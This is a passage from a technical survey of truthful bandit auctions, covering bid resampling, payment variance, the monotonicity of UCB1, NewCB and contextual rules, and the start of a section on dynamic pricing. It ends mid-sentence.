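The auctioneer can avoid the extra run by merging it with the real one. With a small probability $m$, it replaces $b$ with a uniform draw $y$ from $[0,b]$. It runs the rule on the resulting bid, charges $b$ per unit received and, if it replaced the bid, refunds $b\,A(y)/m$. Dividing by $m$ offsets the low probability of a refund, so the average refund is the integral of $A$ from $0$ to $b$.

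That integral is wrong because the auctioneer sometimes lowers the bid, which changes the agent's expected allocation from $A(b)$ to another function $\tilde A(b)$. Truthful payments require the integral of $\tilde A$. In the one-item example with $m = 0.1$, an agent who bids $b > 1$ now wins with probability $1 - 0.1/b$. At a bid of 2 the refund should average 0.931, but this scheme refunds 1. An agent who values the item at 2 gains 1.00 on average from an honest bid and 1.05 from a bid of 4.

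Changing the sampling to match $\tilde A$ would alter the allocation again, and the estimate would still be wrong. Babaioff and colleagues needed a way of lowering bids that estimates the integral of the allocation it produces, and they found one by repeating the procedure. After lowering $b$ to $y$, the auctioneer treats $y$ as the agent's bid. It keeps $y$ with probability $1-m$ and otherwise draws again between 0 and $y$, continuing until it keeps some bid $x$. It then runs the rule on $x$ and, if $x$ differs from $b$, refunds $b\,A(x)/m$.

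The proof takes two steps. Given that the first draw is $y$, the final bid has the same distribution as if the agent had bid $y$ in the first place, so her expected allocation is $\tilde A(y)$. The first draw happens with probability $m$ and is uniform on $[0,b]$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{refund}] \;=\; m\cdot\frac1b\int_0^b \frac{b}{m}\,\tilde A(y)\,dy \;=\; \int_0^b \tilde A(y)\,dy .$$

The charge before refunds averages $b\,\tilde A(b)$, so the expected net payment is exactly the one that makes $\tilde A$ truthful.

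Truthfulness also requires $\tilde A$ to be monotone. The draws multiply the bid by a factor that does not depend on the bid, so for any given draws a higher bid leads to a higher $x$. Since $A$ is monotone, the agent never receives less by bidding higher. The same argument applies when the auctioneer also changes the other agents' bids, provided it draws independently for each agent.

### The mechanism for positive values

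One draw can replace the repeated ones. Each repetition multiplies the bid by another uniform number, and the negative logarithm of a uniform number is exponentially distributed with mean 1. After a first draw the procedure continues with probability $m$ each time, and a sum of that random number of exponentials is itself exponential, with mean $1/(1-m)$. The combined factor therefore has the distribution of $u^{1/(1-m)}$ for a single uniform $u$. The mechanism becomes:

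1. Each agent $i$ submits a bid $b_i$.
2. Independently for each agent, the auctioneer sets $x_i = b_i$ with probability $1-m$. Otherwise it draws $u_i$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and sets $x_i = b_i\,u_i^{1/(1-m)}$.
3. It runs the allocation rule once, on the bids $x$.
4. Agent $i$ pays $b_i A_i(x)$ if the auctioneer kept her bid, and $b_i A_i(x)\left(1-\tfrac1m\right)$ if it changed her bid.

The second payment is negative, so an agent whose bid the auctioneer changed receives money if she still wins anything.

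In the one-item example, suppose the auctioneer resamples only the bid of 2, with $m = 0.1$. With probability 0.9 the bid stays the same, and the bidder wins and pays 2. If the bid changes, she still wins when $2u^{1/0.9} > 1$, which has probability 0.464, and she then receives 18. If she loses, she pays nothing.

| | $m = 0.1$ | $m = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of paying 2 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
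| Probability of a net refund | 0.046 | 0.0050 |
| Size of the net refund | 18 | 198 |
| Mean payment | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| Standard deviation of the payment | 4.2 | 14.1 |

The payment formula gives the same mean. At $m = 0.1$ she wins with probability 0.946, and the integral of her winning probability from 0 to 2 is 0.928, so she should pay $2 \times 0.946 - 0.928 = 0.965$. If her value is 2, her average gain is also 0.928. Bidding 4, which was profitable under the naive scheme, would now reduce it to 0.909.

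Her whole gain comes from the refunds. When the auctioneer keeps her bid, she pays what the item is worth to her and gains nothing. When the auctioneer changes her bid and she still wins, she gets 18 in cash and an item worth 2 to her.

### What the mechanism guarantees

With $k$ agents, the auctioneer leaves all bids unchanged with probability $(1-m)^k$, which is at least $1-km$, and the outcome is then the same as without resampling. An honest agent does not lose in any run, because she never pays more than her value for what she received. If she gets a refund, she receives at most $b_iA_i(x)(1/m - 1)$ net. The mechanism sometimes pays bidders in single runs, but for any click realisation, the average amount an agent pays over the mechanism's draws is never negative.

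These protections were new. An earlier transformation by Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also gave correct average payments for monotone bandit rules, but it could charge an agent more than her bid. According to Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, the charge could reach $(4k)^T$ times the bid, or about $2\times10^{90}$ times for two agents and 100 rounds.

The bound $1-km$ becomes useless when the number of agents $k$ is large, but the loss of welfare need not grow with $k$. If a rule achieves a certain share of the best possible welfare at all bids, resampling reduces that share by at most a fraction $m/(2-m)$, which is how much each bid falls on average. The best outcome for the original bids is still available after resampling, and its average value falls by the same fraction. The rule still achieves the same share of the best possible welfare at the changed bids. For 100 agents and $m = 0.01$,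 $1-km$ is zero, while the welfare bound limits the loss to about 0.5 per cent.

If the allocation rule is monotone for every click realisation, the mechanism is truthful for every click realisation, on average over its own random draws. With a rule that is monotone only on average over clicks, such as UCB1, the mechanism is truthful only on average over clicks.

### The version for costs

In procurement the buyer needs to know how much work a supplier would have received at higher reported costs, so it resamples costs upwards. Babaioff and colleagues allow costs of any size. With probability $m$, the buyer replaces a reported cost $c$ by $y = c/\sqrt{v}$ with $v$ uniform on $[0,1]$, and then treats $y$ as the report in the same repeated way until it settles on a cost $x$. The supplier receives $c\,A(x)$ plus, if the buyer changed her cost, a bonus that works out as

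$$\frac{y^3}{2mc^2}\,A(x).$$

The bonus is large when $y$ is large because such draws are rare. The square root keeps the average cost finite, whereas dividing by $v$ itself would make it infinite. For $m < \tfrac12$, the average cost rises by a factor of $1 + m/(1-2m)$.

Babaioff and colleagues apply this to buying a path through a network in which each link has its own owner and private cost. The usual truthful mechanism needs one shortest-path calculation to choose the path and another to set the payment for each link on it. Resampling needs only one calculation, and at $m = 0.01$ the expected cost of the path is at most about 1 per cent above the minimum.

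A known cost ceiling $\bar c$ simplifies the payment. *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (2015) draws the raised cost uniformly between the report and the ceiling, and repeats the draw with probability $m$. The general payment formula then gives a bonus of $(\bar c - c)A(x)/m$. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 0.3 wins a job at any report below 0.6, and the ceiling is 1. If $m = 0.1$ and only her report is resampled, she receives 0.30 with probability 0.90, 7.30 with probability 0.04, and otherwise nothing. Her average payment is 0.559, compared with a critical payment of 0.6. She never works for less than her cost, but the buyer must be able to pay more than seven times the ceiling for one job.

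### Setting $m$ for a learning mechanism

For bandit auctions, Babaioff and colleagues set $m = 1/T$. If the highest permitted bid is 1, changing bids reduces expected welfare by at most $k$ over the whole run. UCB1's regret therefore keeps the same order, both in the worst case and at a fixed gap. NewCB gives regret of the same order and, because it is monotone for every click realisation, makes the auction truthful for every click realisation.

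For two agents, they also compare randomised and deterministic mechanisms on the same problem, in which the auctioneer does not know the highest possible bid in advance. The $T^{2/3}$ bound for deterministic mechanisms still holds there, but a randomised mechanism can achieve $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

The payments at $m = 1/T$ are extreme. Suppose that in a run of a million rounds, an advertiser who values a click at 1 gets 100,000 clicks if she bids above 0.8 and none if she bids less. In almost every run she pays 100,000, her full value. With a probability of about one in five million, the auctioneer lowers her bid but leaves it above 0.8, and then owes her about 100 billion. Her average gain of 20,000 per run comes entirely from this refund. If she took part in one run a day, she would wait about 14,000 years for it on average.

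An advertiser might well prefer to shade her bid, even though she is guaranteed never to lose. By bidding 0.9 she would keep 10,000 in practically every run, and her average total gain would be less than a thousandth of a unit below what she would get by bidding honestly. Honesty is still her best bid on average, but even a very slight dislike of risk, or doubt about whether the auctioneer could pay 100 billion, would make 0.9 more attractive.

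A larger $m$ helps. By the argument about average bids, resampling adds at most about $mT/2$ to regret, so $m = 1/\sqrt T$ preserves the worst-case $\sqrt T$ rate. Preserving logarithmic regret at a fixed gap requires a smaller $m$, of order $(\log T)/T$ or less. The table compares two choices of $m$ for the same advertiser.

| | $m = 1/1{,}000{,}000$ | $m = 1/1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most that resampling adds to regret | 0.5 | 500 |
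| Net refund | 100 billion | 100 million |
| Chance of a refund in a run | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Mean payment | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Standard deviation of the payment | 45 million | 1.4 million |
| Runs until the standard deviation of the average payment is a tenth of the mean | 31 million | 31,000 |

Babaioff and colleagues acknowledge that refunds can make revenue very low or even negative, but argue that an auctioneer who runs many independent auctions can average out the risk. This is convincing for short auctions. In the one-item example with $m = 0.1$, about 1,900 auctions reduce the standard deviation of the average payment to a tenth of its mean, and a large advertising platform runs far more. The argument is much less convincing for learning mechanisms, where the average must be taken over complete runs. At $m = 1/T$, the auctioneer in the table would need 31 million runs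 of a million rounds each. Averaging also does little for an advertiser who takes part in only a few runs.

### The least possible variance

Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, asked whether another way of changing bids could give steadier payments. They consider every procedure that changes the bids at random, runs an arbitrary monotone rule once and sets payments from the result. For each such procedure they show that truthfulness fixes the payments. If an agent bids $b$ and the rule runs on $x$, she must pay $b\,A(x)\,c(x)$, where in the simplest case

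$$c(x) \;=\; 1 - \frac1b\int_0^b \frac{f_z(x)}{f_b(x)}\,dz$$

and $f_z$ is the probability density of the changed bids when she bids $z$. An agent gets a refund if lower bids would have been much more likely to lead to $x$ than her actual bid was. The formula also shows that the auctioneer must sometimes change bids, since any $x$ that a lower bid could produce must be possible under her actual bid too.

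Under bid resampling, there is also a positive probability that a bid stays exactly as it is. Once the formula allows for this, the integral comes to $b/m$ at every $x$ below $b$. The result is $c = 1 - 1/m$ for a changed bid and $c = 1$ for an unchanged one, which gives a second proof that the mechanism is truthful. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the minus sign on the refund, but the coefficients in its text are correct.)

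With one agent, it is easy to see why the variance cannot be lower. Suppose a procedure keeps the bid with probability $1-m$ and otherwise lowers it. Lower bids almost never turn into exactly $b$, so an unchanged bid reveals nothing about the integral and $c$ must be 1. Now apply the procedure to a rule that gives the agent the same amount whatever she bids. She must pay nothing on average, so $c$ must average zero, and its average over lowered bids must be $-(1-m)/m$. The variance of $c$ is smallest if it takes that value for every lowered bid, and it is then

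$$(1-m) + m\left(\frac{1-m}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{1-m}{m}.$$

Bid resampling achieves exactly this, and it also has the smallest possible maximum refund.

For several agents, Wilkens and Sivan prove that it is best to change each agent's bid independently and with the same probability. This holds whether the auctioneer wants to guarantee a minimum probability of leaving every bid unchanged, a minimum share of the original rule's welfare or a minimum share of its revenue, if the guaranteed level is above $1/e$, or about 37 per cent. With ten agents and a 95 per cent chance of leaving every bid unchanged, $m$ is about 0.005, and the largest net refund is about 194 times the agent's bid for what she received.

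Wilkens and Sivan also show that a single auction with no learning can need resampling. Suppose users click on an advertisement in the first slot 10 per cent of the time and in the second slot 9 per cent of the time, but the auctioneer believes the first figure is 11 per cent. Two advertisers value a click at 1.10 and 1.00. The auctioneer still correctly gives the first slot to the advertiser with the higher value, but its standard prices charge her 0.18 per click instead of 0.10. She gains 0.092 on average, but she would gain 0.099 if she bid zero and took the second slot for free. Resampling restores truthfulness because its payments depend on actual clicks instead of the estimate.

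That method assumes each advertiser has one private number. For agents with a different value for each slot, Wilkens and Sivan use a procedure that drops each agent from the auction with probability $m$ and chooses the outcome with the highest welfare for the rest. An agent who stays in receives the other agents' total welfare, and a dropped agent pays $(1-m)/m$ times that total. The payments are again correct on average, but an honest agent can lose heavily in a single run. The 2013 paper by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins avoids such losses by multiplying all of an agent's values by one random factor, which reduces the problem to one with a single number per agent.

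### What remains open for bandit auctions

The optimality result covers procedures that must work for every monotone rule. One of the worst cases for welfare is a rule that allocates nothing if any bid falls even slightly below its current level, which a sensible bandit rule does not do. Babaioff and colleagues point out that another procedure might do better for some rules, and that the best mechanism for a given problem might not come from such a procedure. They nevertheless conjecture that their trade-off is optimal for bandit auctions, though the 2015 version of their paper still lists this as an open question.

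They also ask how much welfare an auctioneer must lose if it can never pay a refund. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimum loss is between $\sqrt T$, which the best bandit algorithms achieve, and $T^{2/3}$, which explore-then-commit achieves without refunds.

Later work on payment variance addresses other problems. In *Revenue Variance Minimization*, Bojko, McAfee and colleagues (2024) study sales of identical items in which bidders' values are independent draws and there is nothing to learn. Standard auctions then bring in the same average revenue, but the variance differs. Earlier work had shown that, for a single item, a first-price auction has the lowest variance if no bidder may lose money, but first-price auctions are not truthful. For procurement, Chen and colleagues avoid resampling by estimating prices from rounds in which the buyer ignores the bids, but their mechanism is only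 approximately truthful.

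## Which UCB rules are monotone (2010 to 2020)

Bid resampling works with any monotone allocation rule, so an auctioneer who wants a truthful mechanism with low regret only has to find a monotone rule with low regret. Bandit researchers had never looked for one because monotonicity is defined in terms of bids, and standard bandit problems have none. Slivkins (2011) presented the task to them as a new kind of bandit problem in *Monotone Multi-Armed Bandit Allocations*. By then Babaioff and colleagues had found two such rules: UCB1, which is monotone on average over clicks, and NewCB, which is monotone for every click realisation.

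### Counting showings instead of rounds

In the earlier example of UCB1 with B bidding 0.8, A wins round 3 if she bids 0.9 and round 4 if she bids 0.7. She gets one click fewer with the higher bid if users would click on her advertisement in round 4 but not in round 3. But her advertisement is shown twice in the first four rounds with either bid, and the lower bid only delays the second showing from round 3 to round 4. She could exploit this only if she knew which round was better. If every user clicks on her advertisement with the same probability, the two rounds are worth the same to her on average.

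Babaioff and colleagues turn this observation into a proof by rearranging the click realisation. The $k$-th entry in agent $i$'s row now records whether she gets a click the $k$-th time the auctioneer shows her, whichever round that is. Because clicks are independent and each agent's click rate is constant, the rearrangement doesn't change the probability of any possible run. For any fixed realisation in this form, a higher bid never gives an agent fewer clicks under UCB1. Averaging over all such realisations shows that UCB1 is monotone in expectation over clicks.

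The proof for fixed piles uses two runs with the same rival bids, one in which A bids $b$ and one in which she bids $b^+ > b$. The rounds that A does not win go to her rivals in the same order in both runs, until one run has no such rounds left. If the two orders agree for the first $s$ of these rounds, each rival has the same number of showings in both runs and, because her cards come from the same pile, the same clicks. The same rival therefore has the highest index in both runs and gets the next round that A does not win.

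This step uses the single-round version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which UCB1 satisfies. Under this condition, A's bid and record may determine whether A wins a round, but if A loses, they do not affect which rival wins.

Let $N(t)$ and $N^+(t)$ be the number of showings A has had after $t$ rounds with bids $b$ and $b^+$. The proof shows by induction that $N(t) \leq N^+(t)$ for every $t$. If $N(t) < N^+(t)$, one more round can close the difference but not reverse it. If the two numbers are equal, the rivals have also had equally many showings in total, so by the first step every agent has the same record in both runs. The runs then differ only in A's bid, and a higher bid raises only A's index, so if A wins round $t+1$ with $b$, she also wins it with $b^+$. Since she draws from the same pile in both runs, having at least as many showings with $b^+$ gives her at least as many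 clicks. In the example above, A has had two showings after round 3 with the higher bid and one with the lower. After round 4, she has had two with either bid.

The proof requires two small changes to the original UCB1. The first is to replace $\ln t$ with $\ln T$ in its bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$. The original bonus depends on the round number $t$, and A's bid can affect the round in which a rival next wins. Suppose B and C both bid 1, B has 2 clicks from 10 showings, and C has 28 clicks from 40. In round 60, C has the higher index, 1.15 against 1.10. If A wins every round from 60 to 599, the records of B and C stay the same, but in round 600 B has the higher index, 1.33 against 1.27. A's bid could therefore determine which rival wins. The second change is to break ties in a fixed way, such as by lowest agent number, so that the same records always lead to the same choice. Neither change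 affects the order of the regret.

The same proof covers any deterministic algorithm that bases its choices only on clicks and showings, never counts extra clicks against an agent, and satisfies the single-round version of IIA. The proof also works if the auctioneer multiplies the whole index by the bid, because a higher bid still raises only the bidder's own index.

With bid resampling, UCB1 is truthful on average over clicks, and its worst-case regret is still of order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$. The guarantee relies on click rates staying constant. If an advertiser knows that users will click much more towards the end of the run, she may gain by bidding low enough to lose some early rounds so that her ad is shown later.

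It is less clear whether UCB1 needs random payments. The deterministic lower bound on welfare regret assumes truthfulness for every click realisation, so it does not rule out a deterministic mechanism that charges correctly on average over clicks. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins had already found payments that are correct on average, but only for mechanisms that sometimes show agents at random. They noticed that an agent's correct expected payment is a polynomial in the click-through rates, and that the auctioneer can collect each term separately. Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and one term is $5\mu_A^2\mu_B$. If the auctioneer picks agents by coin toss, the probability that it shows A, A and B in the first three rounds and gets a click each time is $\mu_A^2\mu_B/8$. Charging 40 whenever this happens therefore collects the right amount on average. The auctioneer shows agents at random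 only with a small probability, so it has to scale the charges up further. In 2013 they listed as an open question whether any rule with regret as low as UCB1's has deterministic payments that make it truthful on average over clicks.

### How NewCB works

NewCB fixes in advance the rounds in which the auctioneer may learn about each agent. It works as follows.

1. All agents start as active. For each agent, the auctioneer keeps a lower bound $L_i$ and an upper bound $U_i$ on her welfare per showing, $b_i\mu_i$. The bounds start at 0 and $b_i$, with bids scaled so that the highest permitted bid is 1.
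2. Each round has a designated agent, and the agents take turns in a fixed rotation.
3. If the designated agent is active, the auctioneer shows her and updates her record of $n_i$ showings and $c_i$ clicks. It then computes the range $b_i\left(c_i/n_i \pm \sqrt{8\log T/n_i}\right)$ and narrows her interval to the part that overlaps with this range. If they do not overlap, both bounds move to the midpoint of the old interval and stay there.
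4. If the designated agent is no longer active, the auctioneer shows the active agent with the lowest number and ignores the result.
5. After each round, the auctioneer permanently removes any agent whose upper bound is below another active agent's lower bound.

For example, suppose agents A, B and C, numbered in that order, all have a CTR of 50 per cent and bid 1, 0.8 and 0.4 in a run of a million rounds. The table shows their bounds if the measured CTRs equal the true ones.

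| Designated showings each | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.168 to 0.832 | 0.134 to 0.666 | 0.067 to 0.333 |
| 2,500 | 0.290 to 0.710 | 0.232 to 0.568 | removed |
| 36,000 | 0.445 to 0.555 | removed | removed |

C leaves after all three have had 2,407 turns each, at about round 7,200, when her upper bound falls below A's lower bound of 0.286. B leaves at about round 107,400. The total regret is about 4,300, of which B accounts for 3,600. If B had the lowest number, she would also get C's turns until she left, and the regret would be about 7,600.

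If B bids 0.9 instead of 0.8, she stays active until about round 479,000 and gets about 159,600 showings instead of 35,800.

### Why a higher bid never loses a round under NewCB

An agent's record comes only from her own designated rounds, and the bids do not affect where those rounds fall in the click realisation. While she is active, her bid therefore only scales her bounds. If she raises her bid by 10 per cent, both bounds rise by 10 per cent, and nobody else's bounds change.

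The bounds also only tighten, so removing one agent early cannot save another from removal. Suppose the auctioneer removes C because her upper bound has fallen below A's lower bound. Even if the auctioneer had kept tracking C, her lower bound would have stayed below that upper bound and thus below A's lower bound, so A's lower bound would remove any agent that C's could have removed later. If another agent's lower bound removes A in turn, it is higher than A's. An agent is therefore active exactly when her upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of all the agents, including those who have left.

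If A raises her bid by 10 per cent, her upper bound also rises by 10 per cent, while the highest lower bound rises by at most 10 per cent. She is therefore still active whenever she was active before. Her rivals' upper bounds stay the same and the highest lower bound does not fall, so no rival stays active for longer.

A therefore keeps every designated round she won with the lower bid. She also keeps every round she won in place of a removed agent, because that agent is still inactive and no active rival has a lower number than A. So NewCB is pointwise monotone. This would fail if the auctioneer learned from the rounds of removed agents, because bids help determine who wins those rounds.

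NewCB still needs bid resampling to set its payments, because if A had bid less, B might have stayed longer and received clicks that the auctioneer never saw.

NewCB also violates the whole-run version of IIA. If B has the lowest number, a higher bid from A can remove C sooner, which gives C's turns to B. NewCB therefore does not show whether low regret is compatible with both pointwise monotonicity and IIA.

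### The regret of NewCB

Each agent's measured click rate stays within $r = \sqrt{8\log T/n_i}$ of her true rate throughout the run with probability at least $1 - 1/T^2$. Suppose this holds for all agents. Then each agent's true welfare per showing always lies between her bounds, which are at most $2r$ apart. The best agent is never removed, because her upper bound is at least her true welfare, which no rival's lower bound can exceed.

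Consider a rival who falls short of the best agent by $\Delta$. While both are active they have had the same number of turns, give or take one. The rival's upper bound is at most $2r$ above her true welfare, and the best agent's lower bound is at most $2r$ below hers, so the auctioneer removes the rival once $4r < \Delta$. (The published proof allows for the width of only one interval, which affects the constant but not the order.)

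After $t$ rounds, each active agent has had about $t/k$ turns. Any agent who is still active therefore falls short by at most about

$$4\sqrt{\frac{8k\log T}{t}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{128\,k\log T}{t}}.$$

Adding this up over the run gives a worst-case regret of at most about $23\sqrt{kT\log T}$. With a fixed gap, only the best agent is left once this expression falls below the gap, and the losses until then add up to at most about $256\,k\log T/\text{gap}$. Both bounds are of the same order as UCB1's. With the same bonus, UCB1's proof gives a fixed-gap constant of 32 instead of 256. Part of the difference comes from the rotation, because a poor agent with the lowest number can get the turns of agents who have already left.

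### Deterministic and randomised mechanisms compared

Babaioff and colleagues compare the two kinds of mechanism for two agents when the auctioneer does not know the highest permitted bid, $b_{\max}$, in advance. In this setting, the deterministic bound holds without assuming IIA or a scale-free rule.

Suppose a mechanism is normalised and truthful for every click realisation, and its regret is at most of order $b_{\max}T^\gamma$ for every $b_{\max}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem states that a deterministic mechanism must have $\gamma \geq 2/3$, and that a randomised one can achieve $\gamma = 1/2$.

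The randomised mechanism divides both bids by the larger one and then runs NewCB. Babaioff and colleagues check that this rule is still monotone. Dividing the bids changes none of NewCB's choices, because all the bounds it compares are proportional to bids.

Dobzinski and Dughmi had separated the two kinds of mechanism in 2009 for an ordinary sale without learning. But their result assumed a limit on how much the participants could communicate, and Babaioff and colleagues call the problem it used rather unnatural. In that problem, the seller had to sell everything or nothing, and each of two buyers had to get at least one item in any sale.

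### Clicks chosen by an adversary

With bid resampling, NewCB is truthful for every click realisation, even if an adversary chooses the clicks in advance. Its regret can then be very high, because it never brings back an agent it has removed. Suppose agents A and B each bid 1 over a million rounds. Users click on A's advertisement half the time. They never click on B's in the first 10,000 rounds, but always click on it afterwards. NewCB removes B after about 3,500 rounds, and its regret compared with always showing B is about 490,000.

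The mechanism of 2009 for this setting, with regret of order $(k\log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, never removes anyone. Outside the free showings, it draws agent $i$ with probability proportional to

$$(1+\epsilon)^{\,b_i c_i/\max_j b_j},$$

where $c_i$ counts the clicks in her free showings in earlier phases and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A higher bid raises her share of the draws, and the bids do not affect the clicks from which the auctioneer learns. The mechanism ignores the clicks in all other rounds.

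Bandit algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$ in this setting also learn from rounds in which rewards, and therefore bids, influence the choice. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins pointed out in 2013 that neither their own construction nor bid resampling directly applies to these algorithms. Bid resampling requires a monotone algorithm, so someone would first have to show that one of these algorithms is monotone or design one that is. Babaioff and colleagues still listed the lowest possible regret of a truthful mechanism as an open question in November 2015.

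### Click rates that depend on the user

Whether a monotone rule can have low regret depends on how clicks arise. Mandal and Narahari report in *A Novel Ex-Post Truthful Mechanism for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* that if an advertisement's click rate depends on its position or on the other advertisements shown with it, no rule that is monotone for every click realisation has regret growing more slowly than $T$.

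*Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions* (Abhishek, Jain and Gujar, 2020) lets click rates depend on the user instead. In each round the auctioneer sees a list $x$ of $d$ numbers that describe the user, such as age and device. The click rate of agent $i$'s advertisement is $\theta_i \cdot x$, and the auctioneer has to learn the weights $\theta_i$. Regret is measured against showing each user the advertisement of the best agent for that user.

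They start from LinUCB, which estimates $\theta_i$ by regression and gives agent $i$ the index

$$\hat\theta_i\cdot x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_i^{-1}x},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The matrix $A_i$ summarises the users who have seen agent $i$'s advertisement, so the bonus is small when many of them resembled the present user.

Their first rule, ELinUCB-SB, combines these estimates with NewCB's rotation and removals. It shows the designated agent for a batch of rounds and updates her bounds for the average user in the batch. When the designated agent is no longer active, it shows the active agent with the highest estimated welfare for the current user, instead of the one with the lowest number. The rule stays monotone because a higher bid raises only the bidder's own estimated welfare. With bid resampling, the mechanism is truthful for every sequence of clicks and users.

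The weakness of this rule is that it removes agents permanently, although the best agent may vary with the user. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two agents, A and B, who both bid 1. A's click rates are 0.5 for the first type and 0.3 for the second, while B's are 0.2 and 0.4. A is better on average, so the auctioneer eventually removes B. It then loses 0.1 on every user of the second type, or 0.05 per round on average. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be linear in $T$ for this reason.

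Their other rule, SupLinUCB-S, starts with all agents for each user and compares them in stages, with a tolerance that starts at $1/2$ and halves at each stage. If the designated agent is still in contention and her bonus for this user exceeds the tolerance, the auctioneer shows her and learns from the result. If every remaining agent's bonus is within the tolerance, the auctioneer drops those who trail the leader by more than twice the tolerance and moves to the next stage. If a remaining agent's bonus exceeds the tolerance but she is not the designated agent, the auctioneer shows the agent with the highest index times bid and ignores the result.

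Abhishek and colleagues state a regret bound of order $k^2\sqrt{dT\log T}$ for this rule, compared with $k\sqrt{dT\log T}$ without strategic bidders, although the last line of their proof contains an extra factor of $\log T$. The extra $k$ arises because the auctioneer may have to wait up to $k-1$ rounds at a stage for the turn of an agent it still needs to learn about. For seven agents, four features and a million rounds, the stated rate is about 364,000 before any constant factor, so the bound is not very informative for runs of that length.

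They also state that SupLinUCB-S is monotone for every sequence of clicks and users, but they omit the proof, which they say follows the one for their first rule. That proof relies on removals being permanent, whereas in SupLinUCB-S an agent who is eliminated for one user returns for the next. Suppose a slightly higher bid from A is just enough to eliminate B early for one type of user. A then wins B's turns with these users, and the auctioneer stops learning about B at the later stages. When users of another type arrive, for whom B survives the early stage, the auctioneer has to show B to learn about her. With the lower bid, the auctioneer would already have learned enough from the first type to eliminate B and show A. If A would get clicks in these later rounds but not in the earlier ones, the higher bid leaves her with fewer clicks. SupLinUCB-S is therefore not monotone for every click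 realisation, and bid resampling does not make it truthful in that sense.

Abhishek and colleagues simulated both rules with seven agents, 256 kinds of user and a million rounds, and averaged the results over 40 runs. Both had far lower regret than an earlier explore-then-commit mechanism for this setting. With more than seven agents, that mechanism's exploration phase would have filled the whole run. ELinUCB-SB, with batches of 100 rounds, had about a fifth of the regret of SupLinUCB-S, despite its weaker guarantee. Single-round batches gave much higher regret than larger batches.

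The simulated data probably favoured ELinUCB-SB. Abhishek and colleagues drew the user features and the agents' weights at random from positive numbers, so most click rates were around three quarters, while the agents' values per click were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because the values varied much more than the click rates, the same agent was often best for nearly every user, and removing the others did little harm. The agents also always bid honestly, so the results are evidence about learning, not incentives.

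## Learning prices from buyers and sellers who come once or return (2003 to 2026)

In the auctions above, agents report their values and the auctioneer learns how often users click. A shop that sells the same song to a stream of strangers must instead learn what buyers will pay, which it can do only by offering prices and seeing who buys. It chooses among prices instead of agents.

The payment problem disappears if each buyer comes only once. The seller sets a price $p$ using earlier buyers' answers, and the next buyer takes it or leaves it. If her value is $v$, she gains $v-p$ by buying and nothing by refusing. Her answer affects only the prices that later buyers see, so she does best to buy exactly when $v \geq p$. The price is also her critical payment, and the seller knows it before the sale, so calculating the payment requires no unobserved information. The seller can therefore run UCB1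 over prices and keep the mechanism truthful without random bid changes.

The argument assumes that a buyer cannot choose when to arrive. If she could wait, she might hold out for a lower price.

### The cost of not knowing demand

Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton's *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003) studies a seller with unlimited copies of a good who meets $n$ buyers, each of whom wants one copy and values it between 0 and 1. The value of knowing the demand is measured by regret, the revenue lost compared with charging the best single price for the true demand. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, this was the first paper to consider regret minimisation in mechanism design.

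If all buyers have the same unknown value, regret grows only as $\log\log n$. Suppose the seller knows that the value lies in an interval of length $\Delta$. The seller raises the price from the bottom of the interval in steps of $\Delta^2$ until a buyer refuses. This takes at most about $1/\Delta$ sales, each losing at most $\Delta$, and the refusal loses at most 1. Each search therefore loses at most about 2 and shrinks the interval from $\Delta$ to $\Delta^2$. Five searches reduce an interval of length $1/2$ to less than a millionth.

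If values are independent draws from one distribution, the seller has a bandit problem. Let $S(p)$ be the probability that a buyer accepts price $p$, so that expected revenue per buyer is $R(p) = p\,S(p)$. Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply*, explain that Kleinberg and Leighton ran UCB1 on a grid of prices $\delta, 2\delta, 3\delta$ and so on. The best grid price loses little. Rounding the ideal price down to the grid lowers it by at most $\delta$ and cannot put off any buyer, so revenue falls by at most $\delta$ per buyer. A finer grid reduces this loss but gives UCB1 more options to test. With $1/\delta$ prices, the total regret is of order

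$$\delta n + \sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{\delta}} .$$

The table shows both terms for a million buyers, ignoring constants.

| Grid spacing | Loss from the grid | Loss from learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 11,800 |
| 0.024 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 117,500 |

The terms balance at $\delta = (\log n/n)^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $n^{2/3}(\log n)^{1/3}$. Explore-then-commit has the same rate in the click auctions, but here the rate comes from the large number of prices that might be best, not from incentives.

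A smooth demand curve makes the problem easier. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, expected revenue per buyer is $p(1-p)$, and a price at distance $x$ from the ideal 0.5 loses only $x^2$. The grid therefore loses at most about $\delta^2 n$ in total. Prices far from the peak are easy to reject, so the loss from learning is about $(\log n)/\delta^2$. Balancing the two losses gives regret of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, with about 16 prices for a million buyers. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) states Kleinberg and Leighton's result in this form, with a constant that depends on the distribution, and adds that no algorithm can achieve a rate below $\sqrt n$. When an adversary fixes the buyers' values in advance, the best rate is $n^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

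### A limited stock

A seller with few items should not look for the price with the highest revenue per buyer. Suppose 1,000 buyers, with values uniform between 0 and 1, arrive for 100 concert tickets. A price of 0.5 has the highest revenue per buyer, but the tickets sell out after about 200 buyers and bring in 50. A price of 0.9 brings in about 87.

Babaioff and colleagues therefore give each price an index for the whole sale. With $k$ items (here $k$ does not count agents), their CappedUCB algorithm offers the price with the highest

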